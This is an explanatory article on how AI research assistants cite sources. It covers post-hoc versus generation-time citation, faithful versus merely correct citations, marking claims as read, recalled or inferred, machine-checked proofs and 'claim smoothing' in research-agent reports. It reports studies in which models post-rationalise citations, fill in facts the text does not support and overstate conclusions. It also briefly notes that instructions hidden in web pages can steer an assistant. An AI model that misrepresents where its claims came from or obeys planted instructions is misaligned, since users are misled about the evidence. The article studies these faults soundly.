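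A model can write citations along with the text, or a separate step can add them to a finished draft. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all methods. They measured *correctness* and *coverage*. Correctness combines the share of citations that are right with the share of expected citations the system found. Coverage is the share of expected citations present in the answer. The table gives their results for the most elaborate method of each kind.

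| Dataset | During writing: correctness | During writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a trade-off: citing during writing is more precise, but citing afterwards covers more. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision is critical. Averaged over all methods, human raters found adequate support for every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of answers with citations added during writing.

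The trade-off is clear only on FEVER. Even there, a simpler method that retrieves documents and cites during writing scored 77% for correctness and 70% for coverage, almost the same as the best method that cites afterwards. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much as when the citations are added. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines coverage and one component of correctness in nearly the same words, yet one method scored 78% for coverage and 7% for that component.

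Citing afterwards has a drawback that these scores don't capture. If the model has written the claim first, the second step is a search for a page that agrees with it, and that page may have had no part in producing the claim. The search is also unlikely to turn up contrary evidence. A reasonable compromise is to write from retrieved passages, cite them while writing, and use the second step to check and repair the citations.

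The format of a citation can rule out some errors. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of Claude's programming interface that does this. A developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences. The model indicates which sentences it is citing, and the interface returns their exact text and location, as character positions for plain text or page numbers for PDFs. Because the software takes the quotation from the document, the model cannot misquote it. According to Anthropic, the feature also never cites documents or locations that the developer did not supply, and in the company's tests it had better recall and precision than instructing the model to cite.

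The feature ensures that the cited passage exists, but the passage may not support the claim, and some claims may have no citation. It also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, so it wouldn't help if the eviction figure appeared only in a chart.

Web search tools differ in how much they return. For each citation, OpenAI's tool gives the page's address and title, and the position of the cited words in the *answer*. A developer can use this to show which sentence the citation belongs to, but the user still has to find the passage on the page. Anthropic's format for search results returns the address, title and exact cited text, which is enough to display a quotation. OpenAI's tool can also list every address the model consulted, often more than it cited, so a reviewer can see which sources the model did not cite.

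A web link can lead to a specific passage if it includes a *text fragment*, a few words from the page added to the end of the address. The browser scrolls to those words and highlights them, or opens the page at the top if someone has since edited them. Arnold's instructions call for such links whenever the assistant can locate the exact passage. For PDFs, many browsers accept a page number in the address. Having software build these links from the stored passage is safer than having the model type them, because one wrong character can break them.

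### How small a passage can be

A shorter passage is quicker to read but more likely to leave out something necessary. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) studied this problem in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, partly because of their work with journalists who extract facts from police records. In one case, a model had to read a 35-page document and name the officers who used force. The project has more than 3,500 such cases, and the journalists often review whole documents by hand to check the answers.

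Showing users the passages most similar to their question may leave out text that the answer depends on. Lin and colleagues tested whether such passages were sufficient by giving them to GPT-4o and asking the same question again. With the most similar 10% of each document, the model reproduced its full-text answer in 78% of cases for scientific papers, but only 49% for medical abstracts, which are so short that 10% is just a few sentences. They also tried asking models which sentences their answers came from. The sentences GPT-4o picked were enough to reproduce the answer 74% of the time on average, compared with 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, though newer models may do better.

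Lin and colleagues therefore count a selection of sentences as evidence only if the model's answer from those sentences alone is equivalent to its answer from the full text. The selection is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every possible selection is impractical, since a text of *n* sentences has 2*ⁿ* of them. Even deleting sentences one at a time from a full scientific paper took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question.

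Their system, BLIP, is much faster because it first discards large parts of the text:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the answer matches the original. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which halves the range of possibilities each time.
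3. It deletes sentences from the end of the remaining text, keeping each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. After a success it tries to delete two sentences at once, then four, and after a failure it goes back to one.
4. It repeats the deletions until no single sentence can go.

For the scientific papers, this took about eight seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as the original question. Across five datasets, the remaining evidence averaged between 3% and 11% of the text.

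The result always reproduces the model's answer, but the answer may be wrong, and the evidence may be irrelevant even when the answer is right. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking what year a paper came out. A reference-list entry for a different paper can produce the same year without supporting the answer. Similarly, when a user asks for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce the answer. BLIP can offer several separate pieces of evidence to help, but a person has to recognise the relevant one.

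A passage can also be enough for the model but not for a person. In one study, eight participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. In one exception, the passage listed a man as the reporting officer under "Use of force details", which left it unclear whether he had used force himself. In other cases BLIP included context only the model needed, such as an earlier mention of Amazon in a document people already knew was Amazon's. Lin and colleagues suggest letting users expand or shorten the passage.

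The smallest sufficient passage is also likely to leave out qualifications. In OpenAI's guide, the first line of a sample employee handbook allows remote work for up to three days a week. The other two lines add that a manager can approve more and that exceptions may apply for approved accommodations. If someone asks how many days employees may work remotely and the assistant answers "three", the first line is enough to support the answer, but an employee who needs a fourth day has to see the other two. The assistant should therefore start with the smallest sufficient passage and add any nearby sentence that could change what the user does.

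### Dead links and paywalls

A citation is of little use if the user can't open it, so the assistant should test every link when it writes the answer. It should do this even for pages it has read, because it may have read a stored copy, and the live page may have changed or disappeared since. OpenAI's search tool, for example, has a setting that uses only cached or indexed material.

Pages will also move or disappear after the assistant has written its answer, so the citation should include the author, title and date, which often let a user find a page that has moved. A link to an archived copy is better still, because it preserves the wording the assistant relied on. It also helps the user tell a dead page from one that never existed, like the page an AI report cited for the price of Ansys. If the page is gone but the answer quotes it, the user can at least see what it is supposed to have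 said, though not confirm it.

Paywalls are harder to deal with because the original source is often behind one. Arnold's instructions forbid paywalled sources and tell the assistant to look for a public copy if it can find only an abstract. They also suggest sites that distribute papers without the publishers' permission, which a commercial product probably couldn't do. Many papers have a free version on the author's website or a preprint server, but its text can differ from the published version, so the assistant should cite the one it read.

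The assistant should probably be allowed to cite paywalled sources, since a complete ban would sometimes force it to cite a worse source. When it cites one, it could include a short quotation, mark the source as paywalled, and add a free source that reports the same fact. If the assistant could read only the abstract, it should cite the abstract and claim no more than the abstract supports.

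## Marking what was read, recalled and inferred

Most research answers contain some claims that no single passage supports. The assistant may have recalled them from training or inferred them from other facts. Users have to check each kind of claim differently. If the assistant read a claim in a source, the user can open the passage. If it recalled the claim, the user has to search for a source. If it inferred the claim, the user has to check the underlying facts and redo the inference.

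Users who can't tell whether a claim was read, recalled or inferred may check it the wrong way. Someone who looks for a source that states an inferred claim won't find one, and may decide that the assistant made it up. Knowing the kind of claim also helps users see how it might be wrong. For example, a recalled claim about a price or a law may have been true when the model's training ended but be false now.

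US intelligence analysts have to make a similar distinction. *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), sets nine standards for all their analysis. One is to separate the underlying intelligence from the analysts' own assumptions and judgements.

### One answer in two versions

Suppose a councillor asks an assistant whether to replace a town's street lamps with LEDs. The assistant opens a neighbouring town's report on street lighting, then replies:

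> The neighbouring town replaced 4,000 street lamps with LEDs in 2023 for £1.2 million. Its yearly electricity bill for street lighting fell from £400,000 to £160,000. The new lamps will therefore pay for themselves in five years. LED street lamps last about 20 years. The government offers councils interest-free loans for such projects. You could also cut your bill by about 60%.

The first, second, third and sixth sentences link to the report. The fourth links to a lamp manufacturer's page, because the assistant recalled the figure of 20 years and then searched for a page that gave the same figure. The fifth has no link. All six are worded with equal confidence, and the councillor can't tell that the report directly supports only the first two.

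The table gives the same answer with each sentence marked.

| Marked sentence | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| According to the neighbouring town's lighting report, the town replaced 4,000 street lamps with LEDs in 2023 for £1.2 million (page 6). | Read | Open page 6 |
| According to the same report, its yearly electricity bill for street lighting fell from £400,000 to £160,000 (page 9). | Read | Open page 9 |
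| Dividing the cost by the yearly saving suggests that the new lamps will pay for themselves in five years. | Inferred | Divide £1.2 million by £240,000, and consider whether the saving will stay the same |
| From memory, without a search, LED street lamps last about 20 years. | Recalled | Search for their lifespan, ideally in a source that doesn't sell them |
| Also from memory, the government offers councils interest-free loans for such projects, but the scheme may have changed. | Recalled | Look for the current scheme on the government's website |
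| If your lamps are like the ones the neighbouring town replaced, you could also cut your bill by about 60%. | Inferred | Compare the two towns' lamps and electricity prices |

The councillor now knows to check the loans early, since the decision may depend on them and the scheme may have closed. Redoing the division takes seconds, but the result assumes that the saving stays at £240,000 a year and the town pays no interest. The last sentence is the hardest to check. The neighbouring town's bill did fall by 60%, but part of the drop could have come from cheaper electricity, and the councillor's town may already have replaced half its lamps.

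Looking up a recalled claim is usually better than marking it. If the assistant recalls that LED street lamps last 20 years, it should search for how long they last, without putting "20 years" in the query, and use the figure the best source gives. The claim is then read rather than recalled. The assistant should mark a claim as recalled only when it couldn't find a source or had no time to look for one.

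A claim that the assistant read in a source can still be someone's guess. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists nine things that a synthesis of research should keep apart, including direct observations, hypotheses that a paper's authors propose, and conclusions that the AI system reached itself. Nine labels would be too many for most readers, but the assistant can distinguish a measurement from a hypothesis by its choice of verb ("measured", "suspect").

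Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used a shorter list. They gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools had to mark each statement in their syntheses as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. The list has no label for recalled claims, presumably because the tools were given every article, but a model can still draw on its memory when it has the documents.

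### Ways of marking

An assistant can mark a claim's origin in at least four ways.

| Method | Example | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "From memory, LED street lamps last about 20 years." | Longer sentences |
| Labels | "Recalled: LED street lamps last about 20 years." | An extra word per sentence, and a set of terms to learn |
| Separate sections | A heading, "Not looked up", above the sentences about lifespan and loans | The argument is in pieces, and the reader has to reassemble it |
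| Typography | The sentence in grey or italics | No extra words, but a key to learn |

Wording needs no key, and it can also include the reason for caution, as in the sentence about loans. But it lengthened the answer from 62 words to 110, adding eight words per sentence. In a report with 60 such sentences, that would add 480 words, or about two minutes of reading. Readers would probably also start to skip a phrase they had seen 20 times.

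Separate sections work badly for inferred claims because they move a calculation away from its figures. They suit a list of unchecked points in a long report, as long as the list comes early, since many readers never scroll to the end. Typography is the least intrusive method, but colours and italics can disappear when someone pastes the text into an email, and they don't help people who use screen readers.

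There seems to be little direct evidence on which method readers notice most. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested marks that showed how uncertain the AI system was, rather than where a claim came from.

A sensible default is to cite the source for claims the assistant read and to say in words when a claim was recalled or inferred. In the example, only four of the six sentences would then need extra wording. Software could treat any factual sentence with neither a citation nor such wording as an error, which would also catch claims that lost their citations during writing.

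### Origins in the assistant's notes

An assistant can also lose track of a claim's origin before it writes the answer. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a half-finished thread, concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves this to its memory. When the agent later retrieves the note, its own guess can look like a record confirming it. The same can happen in a deep research system, where the model that writes the report works from other models' notes. Each note should therefore include the origin of every claim in it, and the assistant should never count a document it wrote as a source.

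Mistakes about origin also make evidence look stronger than it is. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had AI agents write reports on invented documents, then combined the reports as if each were independent. When all the reports came from a single document, increasing their number from 1 to 32 made the combined estimates far too confident. The share of estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Similarly, if a model recalls a fact learned from a Wikipedia article and then cites that article, the user might count the model's recall and the article as two pieces of evidence when they are only one.

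### Correct and faithful citations

These marks help only if they are accurate, and an assistant may be unable to identify where its own sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two properties of a citation. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement. To be *faithful*, it must also refer to a document that the model retrieved and that causally affected the statement.

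Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. If the model took the answer from its training and then found a document that supported it, the citation is unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be neither correct nor faithful. A user can spot the nightlife citation by opening the document, but can't tell that way whether a correct citation is faithful.

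Systems that add citations to a finished draft post-rationalise by design, but a model can also post-rationalise when it writes citations along with the text. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured whether this made the model more likely to start a citation.

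Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with questions that each asked for a single fact. The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the name in the question ("Uganda") also appeared in the document. Its internal state at the answer ("Kampala") was not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that the model can decide to cite through a process that runs alongside answering, so a citation doesn't show that the model used the document.

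Wallat and colleagues tested a larger model, Command R+, which Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, where they did not support the answer, and asked the same questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

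The test was designed to provoke errors, so these figures don't estimate how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. They also don't show that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the fact in the right document and then mistakenly cited another one that contained the same words.

### Tests of where a claim came from

One way to find out whether a document shaped a sentence is to remove it and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for every sentence in the documents:

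1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, and calculate the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain.

The formula is

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *q* is the probability of the statement, *b* is a constant, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds were enough to pick out the two most important sentences among 98.

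On two small models, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences better than the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. Its scores measure how much a sentence influenced a claim, which can differ from how well the sentence supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence gets a high score even though it doesn't support the claim. A low score is harder to interpret, because removing a sentence may change little if another sentence states the same fact, or if the model could have supplied the fact from memory, even when it took the fact from the document.

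In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) compare the documents a model cites with those that influence its answer. They remove one document at a time, generate the answer again, and score the change from 0 to 1. Changes in wording make up 80% of the score and changes in citations 20%. Their example asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two of its ten documents. By this measure, one of the cited documents had only a weak influence, while seven uncited documents were influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers helped keep the answer stable.

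This is weak evidence of a gap between citation and influence. It comes from a single question, because the researchers switched off the influence measure in their main run of 7,405 questions to save computing time. The score also counts changes in wording that don't change the meaning. It averaged 0.97 in the example, so removing almost any document registered as a large change. If that average covers all ten documents, even the cited document described as "weak" must have scored at least 0.65.

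#### Swapping the facts

A more direct test changes what the documents say. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had relied on the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory. In one case, they changed 1037 to 1866 in the passages on the Seljuk Empire, but the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

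Across five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest. It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least three billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false year was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the test partly measures how firmly a model resists bad evidence.

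Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the recalled claims without swapping anything. The table gives average scores for several kinds of signal. A score is the chance that the method ranks a random recalled claim as more suspicious than a random claim that was read, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when it has no passages | 0.79 |
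| The same change, measured over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to a small judge model | 0.51 |

ContextCite itself scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. Signals measured only with the passages present, such as the model's confidence in the disputed number, carried no usable information about where the claim came from. On five of the six models, these signals scored between 0.46 and 0.58, none distinguishable from chance.

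The proposed explanation is that a model's confidence in a memorised fact is already high, so a passage stating that fact raises it little. With the passage present, the model's confidence in facts it has just read is also high, so confidence alone doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages shows which facts it had already memorised.

But a model can know a fact and still take it from the passage. One Qwen model could produce 220 of the disputed numbers without passages, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. The best detector is therefore too unreliable to show to users, since at most 45% of the claims it flagged as recalled really were. Abbas and colleagues tested only methods that use the models' output probabilities, so methods that use a model's internal states might do better.

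They also argue that checking support cannot reveal a recalled claim, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. This is probably true in ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't show it. The swap had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the recalled claims. For one Qwen model, none of the 35 recalled claims had its number in the cited passage. A person who opened the passage would have seen that the year didn't match. The judge models mostly missed this, which is a weakness of those judges rather than a limit of checking support.

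#### When the document is silent

Newer commercial models may rely on memory in a different situation. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about people who shared their names with 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. None of them relied on memory when the text contradicted what they had learned about the public figure in training.

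When the text gave no occupation, Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, while the other two left it blank. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, yet Luna classified her as an entertainer. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate to 29.3%. Reminding the model that the person might only have the same name as a celebrity reduced it to zero.

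Luna gave some labels for occupation, age and country that the text didn't support, but 98.6% of them were true of the famous person. A fact-check would have passed nearly all of these labels, while comparing them with the text would have caught them. A test that swaps numbers in the text would probably find almost nothing wrong with these models, because they follow the text when it contradicts what they recall. These results come from a labelling task, and the models may behave differently when they write cited answers.

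#### Marks that a log can confirm

An assistant's log records which documents it opened and when, so software can use the log to mark where a claim first appeared. If "20 years" appears in a draft or a search query before it appears in any document, software can mark the claim as "recalled, then supported". If the figure appears first in a document, the mark can be "read". Users can check this order of events, but the marks will sometimes be wrong about where a claim came from, because a model can open a page and still answer from memory, and no current test can reliably identify which sentences came from memory.

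### Does faithfulness matter to users?

One view is that a user needs only a source that supports the claim. A passage that gives the deadline for a tax appeal is equally good evidence whether the assistant read it before or after writing the sentence. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong if the reference is sound. Users can also check for themselves whether a source supports a claim, whereas measuring whether it influenced the answer takes dozens of extra runs and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

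The opposing view is that unfaithful citations mislead users about how the assistant reached its answer. A user who sees five citations may assume that the assistant weighed five documents and would have answered differently if they had disagreed. Wallat and colleagues think this matters most in law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to judge whether they support a claim. Abbas and colleagues go further and say that a passage which agrees with a claim but didn't produce it lacks "confirmatory power".

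How an assistant found a passage affects how strongly the passage supports a claim. Suppose a claim is false and one in ten pages on the subject repeats it. An assistant that opens one page at random will find support 10% of the time. An assistant that searches 20 pages for one that agrees will find support 88% of the time, if the pages are independent. If the claim is true and nine in ten pages state it, the figures are 90% and almost 100%. Support from a single random page is therefore nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, but support from the 20-page search is only about 1.1 times as likely.

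In the street-lamp example, the manufacturer's page supports a lifespan of 20 years. But the assistant was looking for that number and might have passed over an engineers' survey that found 12. If the lamps last 12 years, saving £240,000 a year would total £1.68 million after subtracting the cost of the lamps, instead of £3.6 million. The councillor could confirm the citation and still not learn of the survey.

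The harm here comes from selective searching, which can also happen when a citation is faithful, as when an assistant takes its claim directly from a page it found with a biased query. An assistant that recalls a claim, runs a neutral search and reports any disagreement gives the user good evidence, even though the citation is technically unfaithful. For most users, a record of what the assistant searched for and which sources disagreed would be more useful than a measure of how much each source influenced the claim.

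*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that what supports a statement and what caused it often both matter in the same application. How much each matters depends on the use. Support is enough for a fact that one authoritative document settles, such as the tax deadline. For a question with conflicting evidence, such as whether a drug is safe, users also need to know how the assistant chose its sources. If a user supplies a contract and asks what it requires, an answer from memory about what contracts usually require doesn't answer the question, though a careful check of support should catch it.

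Knowing what caused a sentence matters most to developers and auditors. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and the assistant may obey them without citing the page. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

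## Making inferred claims checkable

To check an inferred claim, a user has to redo the inference, and labeling the claim as inferred doesn't help with that. The assistant should also provide what it used. For a calculation, it should give the inputs and the formula, for a mathematical proof, a file that a computer can check, and for a conclusion drawn from many sources, the evidence on both sides.

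### Calculations

To check a calculation, a user needs each input with its source, the formula, and a way to run it again, such as a spreadsheet or a few lines of code. Suppose the assistant tells the councillor from the street-lamp example that the neighbouring town's LEDs will pay for themselves in three years and four months. Nothing in that sentence looks wrong. The assistant also supplies this table:

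| Input | Value | Row in the lighting report | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1,200,000 | Replacement of 4,000 lamps, total | 6 |
| Old bill | £400,000 | Electricity, street lighting, 2022 | 9 |
| New bill | £40,000 | Electricity, traffic signals, 2024 | 9 |

The formula is

payback time = cost / (old bill − new bill) = £1,200,000 / £360,000 ≈ 3.3 years.

The third row is about traffic signals. The councillor can see this without opening the report, then find the right figure on page 9 (£160,000) and enter it to get five years. The councillor can also use the sheet to test an assumption. If electricity became 25% cheaper, the yearly saving would fall from £240,000 to £180,000, and the lamps would take 6.7 years to pay for themselves.

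The error is easy to find because the table copies the source's wording. If the assistant had given only its own label, "new bill", £40,000 would have looked plausible.

Rerunning a calculation catches arithmetic errors but not a bad formula. If a cost formula leaves out interest and maintenance, for example, rerunning it will leave them out again. Users have to read the formula to catch the omission, so the assistant should keep it short and name its inputs in ordinary words.

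#### Symbolic references

A model can also make mistakes when it copies numbers into prose. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid this: the model writes the name of a data field wherever a value should appear, and software fills in the value. A user can hover over a number to see which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of a basketball team's points in the first two quarters. The software does the arithmetic and keeps links to both inputs.

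The researchers tested the method on summaries of basketball games, which draw on large tables of statistics. Three of them checked the references in summaries of 20 games and found that more than 99.5% pointed to the right field, whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the summaries. A simple program that searched the table for matching values after the summaries were written was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because the same number often appears in several fields. Creating the links during writing is therefore much safer.

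Symbolic references can also make the arithmetic more reliable. On 200 school maths problems altered to include very large numbers, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time with symbolic references and 64% when it reasoned in words alone. With the original numbers, it scored 95% using either method.

Symbolic references made checking faster but did not help people spot errors. In one study, 60 participants each judged whether four summaries, two with hover links and two without, matched the statistics. The researchers had planted errors by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most two. With links, participants took 20% less time, found the task 14% easier, and were 5% more confident in their verdicts. Hovering over a planted error would have shown that the number came from the wrong field, so some participants probably missed errors even with the evidence on screen.

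A sentence can contain a correct number and still be wrong, for example by attributing a saving to LEDs when part of it came from cheaper electricity. The method also starts from a table that someone already trusts. A research assistant usually has to build the table from web pages, so every field needs a link to the passage it came from. Software can then confirm that the value appears in that passage.

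### Proofs

Checking a mathematical proof by hand can take experts months. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. If someone writes a proof in enough detail, a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check every step automatically, so readers can trust the steps without reading them.

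Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote such a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has about 13 million lines, but a reader has to check only one of them, the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. People wrote that line, and the agents wrote the rest.

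The reader has to check the statement because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Suppose someone wrote the theorem for every whole number *n* greater than 2 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. That mistake is unlikely with Fermat's theorem, but a similar one would be easy to miss in a statement with 20 conditions.

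Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains how the company checked the result:

1. The platform that the agents used had checked each theorem separately, taking the theorems it relied on as given. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as one project. The build fails if the proof uses anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, or if it contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
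2. A tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matches one in a reference file, which relies only on Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. It also ran the whole proof through Lean's core checker again.
3. A second checker, nanoda, which is a separate program written in a different language, accepted every part of the proof.

The second checker matters because proof assistants can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Two separately written checkers are much less likely to both accept a bogus proof.

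Even when the main theorem is secure, people can misdescribe what else the project proved. The proof relies on results by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. Anthropic warns readers in its documentation not to cite these as the general theorems. An assistant that skimmed the list of milestones and reported that Claude had formalised "Mazur's theorem" would overstate the result.

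The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* similarly reports that a formal result was narrower than the original announcement suggested. OpenAI's Lean-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow establishes two statements, labelled C and D, from the official description of a famous prize problem. A reader could learn this from the formal statement of the result without following the proof.

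Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check in this way because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. In a 2025 discussion on the Lean community's Zulip chat, a member of a team that had used an AI agent to formalise mathematics said they checked the critical statements by hand.

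An assistant that reports a machine-checked proof should therefore give:

- the claim in plain language, beside the formal statement
- the definitions that the statement uses
- the axioms, and the names and versions of the checkers
- the files, with instructions for running the check again.

An assistant should also say how much of the checking has been done. When the platform Prove2Me first marked Fermat's theorem as proved, someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. A Claude agent recommended the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, so most users will have to rely on someone else's check.

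A formal proof also doesn't help a reader understand why the theorem is true. Anthropic published this proof without comments, and says formal proofs should not replace explanations written for people.

Few inferences in a research report can be written as formal proofs, since most depend on facts about the world. The proof checker Lean could confirm that saving £240,000 a year recovers £1.2 million in five years, but not that the saving will last.

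### Smoothing in syntheses

Conclusions drawn from many sources are the hardest to check. The user would have to read all the sources, weigh them, and decide whether the conclusion is a fair account of them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study a common fault in such conclusions, which they call *smoothing*. A claim is smoothed if it meets three conditions:

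1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

Because of the second condition, a user who opens one citation may well find support, and scores that compare single sentences with their citations can miss smoothing. In one report, GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that generating images from "tokens" looked more promising than the rival method, diffusion. A paper on Emu3, a token-based model, supports this because people preferred Emu3's images to those of a leading diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than that model on an automatic test.

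Singha Roy and colleagues found three recurring patterns. Some reports combined separate findings into a claim that no source had tested. One named three techniques that each make AI models more efficient, then asserted that together they would keep a very large model fast. Other reports extended a result beyond the conditions in which it held, for example by claiming that a whole family of image models had an advantage that only some had shown. Others used conclusive language, such as saying that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only reduces.

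The wording of the question also seems to affect smoothing, which was more pronounced when the user asked which of two approaches was more promising or requested an overview of a topic. An assistant asked to pick the more promising approach may leave out evidence that neither is clearly ahead.

#### How SmoothScore works

SmoothScore uses language models to measure smoothing in a finished report:

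1. One model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, including any qualifications in the surrounding text.
2. A "support" agent reads every document the report cites and collects evidence for each conclusion. A "skeptic" agent reads the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The skeptic also marks evidence that merely confirms a limitation the report has already admitted.
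3. The system groups the evidence by aspect, such as performance or cost, so that findings about the same issue sit side by side.
4. A judge model, GPT-5, scores each conclusion by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion otherwise unchanged |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope, comparison or level of confidence |
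| 4 | Substantially narrow or rebalance the conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge considers what the evidence shows as well as how much there is on each side. One report predicted that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, would become a mainstream part of building reasoning models. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this claim and 77 against, but the judge still gave it a score of 2. Most of the objections were about cases where the method works poorly, which doesn't prevent it from being mainstream.

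#### Results by system

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. The first two columns below give the range across those benchmarks. The last column covers only ResearcherBench, the largest of the four, with 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
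| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
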